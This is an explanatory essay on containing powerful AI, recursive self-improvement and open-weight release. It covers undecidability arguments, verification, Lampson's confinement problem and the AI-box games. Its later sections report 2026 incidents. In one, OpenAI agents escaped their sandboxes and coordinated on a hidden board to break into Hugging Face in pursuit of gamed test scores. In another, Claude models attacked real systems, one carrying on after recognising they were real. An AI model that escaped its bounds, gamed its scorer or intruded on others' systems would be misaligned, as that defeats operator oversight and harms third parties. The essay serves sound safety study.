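# Containing powerful AI, preventing its self-improvement, and the effect of open-weight release

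## What containment, self-improvement and open weights mean

Containment means keeping a running artificial intelligence (AI) system within the actions and connections its operators have allowed. Self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which can then help more. Open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The three subjects are linked by the worry that a system capable of causing a catastrophe might escape containment or speed up the building of its own successors, and that unsupervised people might obtain a copy. Some researchers and company heads think publishing the most capable models makes this more likely, while others think publication is one of the better protections against it.

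### How developers make and run a model

The leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the model processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, and much of the argument over open release stems from this difference in cost.

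Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer may show the model worked examples from one field, such as radiology images, or reward the outputs the developer wants and penalise the rest. Distillation is a variant in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

Inference is the use of the finished model to compute an answer to a request. It needs computing power too, and newer "reasoning" models use more of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Training compute and inference compute are separate budgets, so a person who could never afford to train a model may well be able to afford to run it.

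A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, with software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little or no human supervision. Containment matters most for agents, because an agent with a network connection has many more boundaries to cross than a chatbot that returns text to a reader.

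### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it. A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse of the model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is easy to confuse with one that lacks the information, but the model that refuses usually still contains it.

Fine-tuning trains a model to refuse some requests, and those refusals are part of its weights. Other safeguards belong to the service around the model, which filters requests and answers, monitors use and bans accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the service's filters and monitoring, and can then use fine-tuning to undo the refusals. Bengio and colleagues write that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, so the concern is with highly motivated people.

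### Levels of access

A developer chooses how much of a model to hand over, and that choice settles what the developer can still prevent afterwards.

| Level of access | What an outside user can do | What the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Any use at all, short of theft or a failure of containment |
| Selected partners | Test or use the model under agreed terms | Any partner's access; wider release if testing turns up a flaw |
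| Paid or public service | Send requests through an app or from their own software; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's machines | Individual requests, accounts, or the whole service; a repair reaches every user at once |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, fine-tune and copy the model on their own hardware, with or without its safeguards | Very little: the developer can enforce a licence in court or ask websites to take copies down |
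| Full open source | All of that, and also study or repeat the training with the published code and data | Less still, since the licence permits use, changes and sharing |

The drop from the third level to the fourth is by far the largest. As long as the developer, or a host working for it, runs the computers, every decision is reversible. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system on which Claude runs. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to inspect or ban.

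A developer also cannot take back weights after publishing them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

In public debate, people often use "open source" loosely for everything from the fourth level up. The weights of Meta's Llama models, for instance, can be downloaded, so the models are open-weight. Most specialists would not call them open source, because Meta attached restrictive licence terms and did not release the training code.

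Theft can move a model down this table without any decision by its developer. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. But they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence about the future.

### Two different things called "containing AI"

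People use "containing AI" for two tasks that have little in common. One is to limit what a particular running system can do, such as which files it may open and which networks it may reach, and to ensure that an operator can halt it. This is what "containment" means here. The other is to prevent the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, whether through published weights, theft, distillation or independent rediscovery.

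A model can be contained but widely spread, or escape containment without its weights being released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was a failure of containment because the agents went where they should not have gone, but the break-in did not require anyone outside OpenAI to hold the weights. The reverse case is more ordinary. A hospital might run a downloaded model on a computer with no network connection, where it does exactly what the staff allow, while a million other people hold the same file and do as they please with it. Isolation and off-switches help with containment, while limiting spread depends on security against thieves, release decisions and how cheaply a rival can reproduce the result.

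A breach of containment can also fall well short of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination. Stafforini reproduces the passage in an online collection of quotations.

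The version usually cited came a few years later, in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

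"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises establish that the machine would be a better designer than any human, but not that each generation would improve on the last by as much as the last improved on its predecessor. Without that, the series could level off. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Chalmers on this and treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

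Good also attached a condition to his claim that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. The machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations, including Yudkowsky's, omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Containment was part of Good's argument from the start, though he left the method to the machine.

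Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in the 2000s under the name "recursive self-improvement". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace his definition, which requires a system to improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. A chess program that tunes its own play meets this definition only if it also gets better at finding improvements. According to a later summary of his 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky at first expected such a process either to level off or to accelerate explosively, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. His 2013 paper added a middle case, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Which case holds depends on whether each improvement leads to at least one more of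 the same size.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong, recursive form, and that most autonomous loops level off quickly. Their evidence comes largely from models that revise their own answers, prompts or code, and some of it dates from 2023. It is weak evidence about a company in which human researchers and AI agents build the next model together, and self-improvement could plausibly come about that way first.

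### The openness dispute since 2015

The dispute over release began in earnest when OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, as hosted today, OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the text on the same day with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that longer wording a day later. The shorter wording was in circulation by 17 December, so the word "safely" seems to have disappeared within a week.

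The journalist Steven Levy asked the laboratory's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether open AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that if many people had AIs, together they would hold off the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain the few who do harm. He said the real danger was one overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the exchange had overlooked a problem, since "using" a superhuman AI presupposes control over it. He pictured a race between a careful developer, who tests for years, and a careless one, who does not. If the careful developer publishes along the way, the careless one can take the work and switch it on at once, so the least careful person in the world determines how soon it is switched on. And if AI passes from subhuman to superhuman in weeks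 (a "hard takeoff"), there is no period in which many comparable AIs could balance one another. Alexander granted that openness does prevent a monopoly where progress is slow and control is easy. His case therefore depends heavily on a hard takeoff, and his main support for one was an analogy with human evolution, which is suggestive but includes no measurements of software.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted much of this. He wrote that it would make sense to become "less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI, but that sharing the science was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped recruitment (republished in Willison, 2024).

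The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its first academic treatment in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argued that openness comes in several kinds, each a matter of degree, so it is a mistake to judge them all together. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed good to him in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code and scientific results could make the race between developers closer near the end, until none could take a precaution that slowed it down and still compete, though it might also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits.

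OpenAI promised papers, code and shared patents, and Bostrom's working definition covered code, algorithms and ideas, so the early dispute was not chiefly about weights. A rival who downloaded those things still had to pay for training, whereas one who downloads weights gets a trained model, which raises the stakes of the same dispute today. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disputed part of their case within days.

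### The worry as a chain of claims

Four claims make up the full worry, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Containment may fail. A developer may be unable to keep a sufficiently capable system within its bounds, or to know beforehand that the bounds will hold.
2. AI may speed up its own development, perhaps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power.
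3. Individuals or small groups may come to hold such systems, which takes the weights, the hardware to run them and the skill to use both.
4. Open release may hasten this, or make a catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise be.

The fourth claim is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Publishing a dangerous model can add little risk if equally good ones are already public. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

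People have long accepted some of these claims and rejected others. Good was sure of the second claim and hoped the machine itself would take care of the first. In 2015, Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence and reach everyone, and he thought the third claim described a safer world. Alexander thought the third hardly mattered, because nobody would "hold" the system after a hard takeoff.

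All four claims are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, gives all four about a 24 per cent chance. But harm does not require all four. An agent can break out of a test and do damage without ever improving itself, and a criminal can misuse a downloaded model that is no better at AI research than last year's. A person who thinks self-improvement is impossible therefore still has to decide about open weights. Someone who accepts the first three claims may still favour release if wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

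## Whether a containment check can be proved to work

A developer might want a program that reads an AI system's code and reports, before the system runs, whether it will stay within its bounds. A theorem from the 1930s limits what any such program can do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) concluded from this theorem that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, is impossible in principle.

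### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still neither proved nor disproved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first exception, will halt only if the conjecture is false, so nobody knows whether it will halt. Running it can't show that it will never halt, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day.

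The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program would stop. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. In a simplified version of the proof, suppose that one does exist, called Halts. A second program, Contrary, could then run Halts on Contrary's own code and do the opposite of the prediction. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

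Turing worked with what we now call Turing machines, idealised computers with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. Squaring the input is one example. A programmer can put any computation in front of a squaring program, and the combination squares its input only if that computation finishes. A procedure that could tell whether any given program squares its input could therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. Those are easy to decide, and practical checkers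 depend on them.

### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same construction to harm.

1. Suppose that a procedure, Harm, always reports correctly whether running a program R on an input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
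4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for this to work, because Harm only needs its description.

No single procedure can therefore correctly sort every combination of program and input into harmful and harmless, but this does not show that any particular program is impossible to classify. To apply the result to superintelligence, the authors assume that the machine's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation.

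The result also depends on how the paper defines "containable". A machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Without the second condition, the problem would be trivial, because a strategy could prevent all harm by blocking everything. The paper proves that it is impossible to block every harmful action while permitting every harmless one.

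The paper concedes that approximate checkers are possible, and says that at best they can achieve an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But this rate combines two errors with very different consequences, approving a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one. A checker can avoid the first error completely if its users tolerate enough of the second.

### Whether we could recognise a superintelligence

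Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so under Rice's theorem no procedure can determine for every program whether it has this property.

The theorem is correct but has little practical force, because it excludes only an infallible test that works on any program whatever, and nobody assesses AI that way. No procedure can recognise every program that squares numbers either, but people can still recognise a calculator. An evaluator has one system to judge and can set it tasks. A more realistic worry, which would remain even if the halting problem had a solution, is that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for distrusting purely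 experimental evidence.

### The reply about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objected to press coverage that took the proof to mean that any complex AI must have unintended consequences. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER pointed out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, to show that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

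CSER also rejected the added assumption, because a designer could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It conceded that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk.

The Busy Beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used as an example, is a good test of the first point. The problem is to find how long a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. No procedure solves this for every number of states, and in 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could still cite about 40 five-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled all of them. It classified 181,385,789 machines using a series of specialised programs, each of which recognises certain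 families and returns "unknown" for the rest. None of the programs could classify 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. Most of the methods prove that a machine never stops by finding a set of configurations that includes every one the machine can reach, has no exit and contains no halting configuration.

So a large, definite collection of programs was settled completely, even though no universal method exists. About 1,200 six-state machines, however, remain unsettled. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a conjecture that resembles a notoriously hard problem in number theory. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but nobody can prove that from the axioms.

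CSER wrote that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. People did design the 748-state machine for that purpose. Antihydra fits CSER's claim less well. It may yet have a proof, but nobody set out to make it difficult, and researchers found it while working through small machines systematically. Training a neural network resembles that search more than it resembles ordinary programming, because an algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights. CSER's reply is therefore strongest for software written with verification in mind. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that a fixed proof system can lack the descriptive capacity for the information in an individual case, however much computing power is available.

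The point about arbitrary subroutines is right about what designers could do, but developers often give AI agents a command line, where an agent can write and run almost any program.

### A checker that is never wrong when it approves

Suppose the rule is "never send data over the network", and programs can reach the network only through a SEND instruction. A simple checker reads a program's text. It approves the program if it finds no SEND and no instruction that would run newly written code, and rejects it otherwise.

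| Program | What it would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and print the sum | Never sends | Approve |
| Print the word "hello" forever | Never sends, never halts | Approve |
| If 2 + 2 = 5, SEND a file | Never sends | Reject |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture; on finding one, SEND a file | Nobody knows | Reject |
| SEND a file at once | Sends | Reject |

Every approval is correct, because a program without the instruction cannot send anything. The checker does not need to know whether a program halts, as the second row shows. The program in the fourth row has the same structure as HaltHarm, and the checker refuses it.

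As a result, it also rejects harmless programs such as the third. A better checker could work out that 2 + 2 is not 5 and approve that one, but any checker that always answers and never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only a finite number, a programmer could list them as exceptions and have the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

### Finite computers and self-modification

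Real computers have finite memory, and the halting problem is solvable for a deterministic machine with finite memory. Such a machine must eventually either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself. But the number of configurations can make this impractical to check. A million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

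Time limits are easier to apply. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI so that it always reaches a final state within a finite number of steps, with safety as a guaranteed property of the architecture. Such a program is certain to halt, but it can still do harm before it halts. Predicting what an arbitrary program will do within its time limit may also take about as long as running it.

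In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that checking a single fixed, finite system is decidable, but shows that it is intractable in the worst case. For systems that rewrite themselves, he argues that no algorithm can determine from a system's certified safety whether its next modification will preserve that safety, and that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep an automatic certificate.

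The argument matters for self-improvement, but it again concerns arbitrary systems. A developer could require every modification to pass a cautious checker and discard those that fail. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. His theorem does not show how much useful improvement would pass the checker, which is an empirical question.

### Neural networks and the definition of harm

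Large neural networks make it harder both to inspect the program and to define the property being checked. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text it produces, so halting is no obstacle at that level. But nothing in its billions of weights corresponds to a SEND instruction that a checker could look for. And "harms nobody" has no agreed formal definition, unlike "contains no SEND".

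Dalrymple and colleagues say a full guarantee would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, though proposals exist. They argue for trying because testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

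A proof of this kind depends on its world model, so it could hold even while the system did damage through an effect that the model left out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Research has therefore moved towards narrower settings. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a £59 million British government programme that includes work on AI for coordinating batteries and electric vehicles on the power grid, where a specification can refer to known equipment.

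### Proving the layer around the model

A developer can also leave the model unverified and prove properties of the ordinary software through which it acts. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their proof assumes the AI may issue any permitted type of action in any order. It shows that the framework still reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed every proof in two example agents.

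This avoids the HaltHarm construction. The model may run any computation, and whether that computation halts does not matter if the layer blocks the harmful action. The guarantee also does not weaken as models become more capable.

The proof still has large gaps. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that adding a general command line would reduce the guarantee to whatever the command line allows. The proof assumes that every outside effect goes through the interface, so it does not cover flaws in the operating system, such as one they cite in the Linux kernel that lay dormant for nearly a decade. It does not cover truthfulness or manipulation either. If the approved tools included e-mail, an agent could send a persuasive lie and the proof would still hold. The specification can also be empty. In one test, the language models drafting the formal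 conditions left a field unused, so one safety condition restricted nothing, but it still passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks.

Verification has long been limited to small pieces of software because of its cost. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for AI-run laboratories, notes that in comparable designs the verified components are typically a small fraction of the code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects coding agents to make proofs cheaper and more widely usable, and there is some early evidence of this. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that a four-week project used AI agents to prove key cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and humans reviewed the key stages.

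### What the theorem adds to the practical case

The theorem rules out a universal scanner that can check any AI system and always give the right answer. A law that required developers to run every system through such a scanner would be impossible to follow. Developers have to restrict what they build, reject some harmless systems, or accept some risk of approving a harmful one. Better tools can make these tradeoffs less severe but can't eliminate them.

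The theorem does not give the probability that a particular system will escape, and it would hold even if every AI system were harmless. The chance of escape depends on how narrow the interface is, what bugs lie beneath it and whether the operators can be fooled. Some barriers do not rely on prediction. For example, an operator can unplug a network cable without knowing how the program would have used it.

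## Keeping a running system inside its bounds

An operator could contain a machine almost perfectly by disconnecting it from the network and removing the screen, the keyboard and every other way for it to affect people, but the machine would then be useless. Any useful output changes what somebody knows or does, which gives the system some influence on the world. Operators who want a useful system therefore have to decide which influences to allow.

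### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this trade-off on the shared computers of the 1970s, where a customer might run another company's program on private data. In *A note on the confinement problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to confine a program while it runs so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. He used examples to show the boundaries of the problem and argued informally for conditions that any solution must meet.

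A program can convey information through almost anything that others can observe, so closing the obvious channels is not enough. For example, a tax program might run for one minute if a customer's income is below a certain figure and for two minutes if it is above. Anyone who sees the bill for computer time could then tell whether the income is above that figure, even though the program never sent a message.

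Lampson could make an exception for the caller because the caller supplied the data and is the party that confinement protects. With a powerful AI, the caller may be the one at risk. The answer could be false or manipulative, or it could be software that does damage when the user runs it. Even perfect confinement in Lampson's sense would let all of these through.

### The leakproof ideal

In 2010 David Chalmers considered how people might study machines more intelligent than themselves before giving them access to the world. He suggested building the machines inside a simulated environment from which nothing could leak out, an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity". But he argued that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe the simulation, and what they observe affects them.

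Observation matters because people can release the system by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, and many of the benefits they hope for require them to do so. A system with a good enough model of human psychology could behave in ways that led its observers to release it, even without talking to them. Chalmers therefore thought that information must not leak in either, which rules out conversation and access to human writing. Language models have never met this condition, because developers train them on human writing.

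Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. This assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system could get an observer to make almost any decision, and nobody has a way to measure that. He was more hopeful about the early stages, when people might watch the systems for a while without giving them control. But he didn't say how capable a system must be before watching it becomes unsafe, which a developer would need to know.

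In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a looser arrangement, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Much of the danger comes from how people use the answers. An engineer who could have designed a bridge unaided can check an oracle's design for one, but often nobody can check the answers to the questions most worth asking.

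### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky used role-play to argue that talk alone could free a contained AI. One person plays the AI, another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out, and they type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player has to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, and may not trick him into typing that it is released or offer him any real-world reward. The gatekeeper may refuse without giving a reason, but has to keep talking. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI twice, promising to pay $10 and then $20 if he failed, and both gatekeepers let him out. *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on a personal website, lists five games, of which the AI player won three and the gatekeeper won two.

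The players agreed to reveal nothing but the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because people who do not know what happened cannot convince themselves that it would never have worked on them. When *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) discussed a game openly, one reader reacted in the way he wanted to prevent, commenting that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But secrecy also stops anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. The winning argument may have been one that a real AI could use, or it may have worked only because both people knew they were playing a game.

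A win for the AI player shows that at least one person, under those rules, could be persuaded to release the AI, which refutes the claim that this could never happen. It doesn't show how often it would happen, because the players were few and chose to take part, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost only a game. The rules also remove precautions that an institution would use. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. A reader of *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, whose author lost, remarked that with a real AI they would often want to think overnight and ask other people. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and wrote new rules after finding the existing ones lacking.

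Gatekeeper wins are no more reassuring, because a human volunteer playing the AI is a poor substitute for a superhuman persuader. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### What each kind of bound costs

Operators can choose bounds of very different strictness, and they can combine them.

| Bound | Cost in usefulness | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | No live information, remote users or direct action; staff must carry data in and results out | The isolation is complete, and nothing the staff carry out does harm |
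| Limited questions and answers | No open-ended help, and no action except through people | People can judge the answers, and the system has no other channel |
| Limited permissions for an agent | The agent cannot do tasks that need a forbidden tool | The software that enforces the limits has no usable flaw, and the permitted actions are safe in combination |

Complete disconnection is no use to a company that wants an agent to book travel or answer customers.

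Restricting an AI to narrow answers gives it less room to persuade people. Twenty yes-or-no answers convey at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one message from 1,048,576. A 1,000-character reply using a set of 64 characters can convey up to 6,000 bits, enough for an argument or a short program. But limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm from acting on a wrong answer. The answer to "Is this drug safe?" takes only one bit, and a mistake could kill people. Yes-or-no answers are also far too limited to be a practical way to obtain the design of a new drug.

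Operators need to trust an AI less if they ask it only for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, factoring a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check the factors by multiplying them together. Much of the work that people want from AI, such as business advice or a diagnosis, can't be checked so easily.

Limiting permissions is the least burdensome way to contain an AI, so it suits commercial agents. An agent that writes software usually has to run code and install packages that other people wrote, and it works better if it can read documentation online. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also lets it do more if it goes outside its task. The software that enforces the limits is usually a large, ordinary program that nobody has proved correct.

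### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI breach of July 2026 began with models that had limited permissions. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The most active was an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another, but it let them install software through a service it hosted. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time.

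The agents reached the public internet and one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company reported no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators access for six days. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Others read the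 board and declined to take part.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. The agents had misjudged the scorer, and according to OpenAI the effort did not improve their results.

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and removed the software-installation service from the affected research environment. At first it also blocked all outgoing network traffic from that environment. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during tool-using training and evaluation. This applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also paused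 some training.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and victim.

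Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In four runs, the model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's real data. In the fifth, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, the model compromised another organisation's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

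The models' written reasoning shows how each responded to the evidence that its targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, acknowledged in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had broken in by then. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but cautions that it was not a controlled comparison. The three models also faced different scenarios, so their age may explain little of the difference.

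Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It has since promised wider continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its vendors.

### Two readings of the incidents

One interpretation is that containment is failing because the systems have become too capable for it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat. The rival interpretation is that the tests were badly configured and run without the usual safeguards, and that ordinary engineering can fix these problems. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own case, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the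 model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

Anthropic is largely right about the boundary. Its incidents cannot show whether a sealed environment would have held, because nobody had sealed the environment. Ordinary precautions would have included testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and telling the models which systems were off limits. The models' behaviour is harder to excuse, since Opus 4.7 continued after acknowledging that its target was real. But a hacking test instructs the model to attack, so it is a poor guide to how the same model would behave when doing office work.

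OpenAI's case is more mixed, though much of it looks like poor operation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere were not running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

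The tests also gave the agents unusual reasons to misbehave. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI allowed some agents far more computation than its public products do, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board and use it. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT service, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

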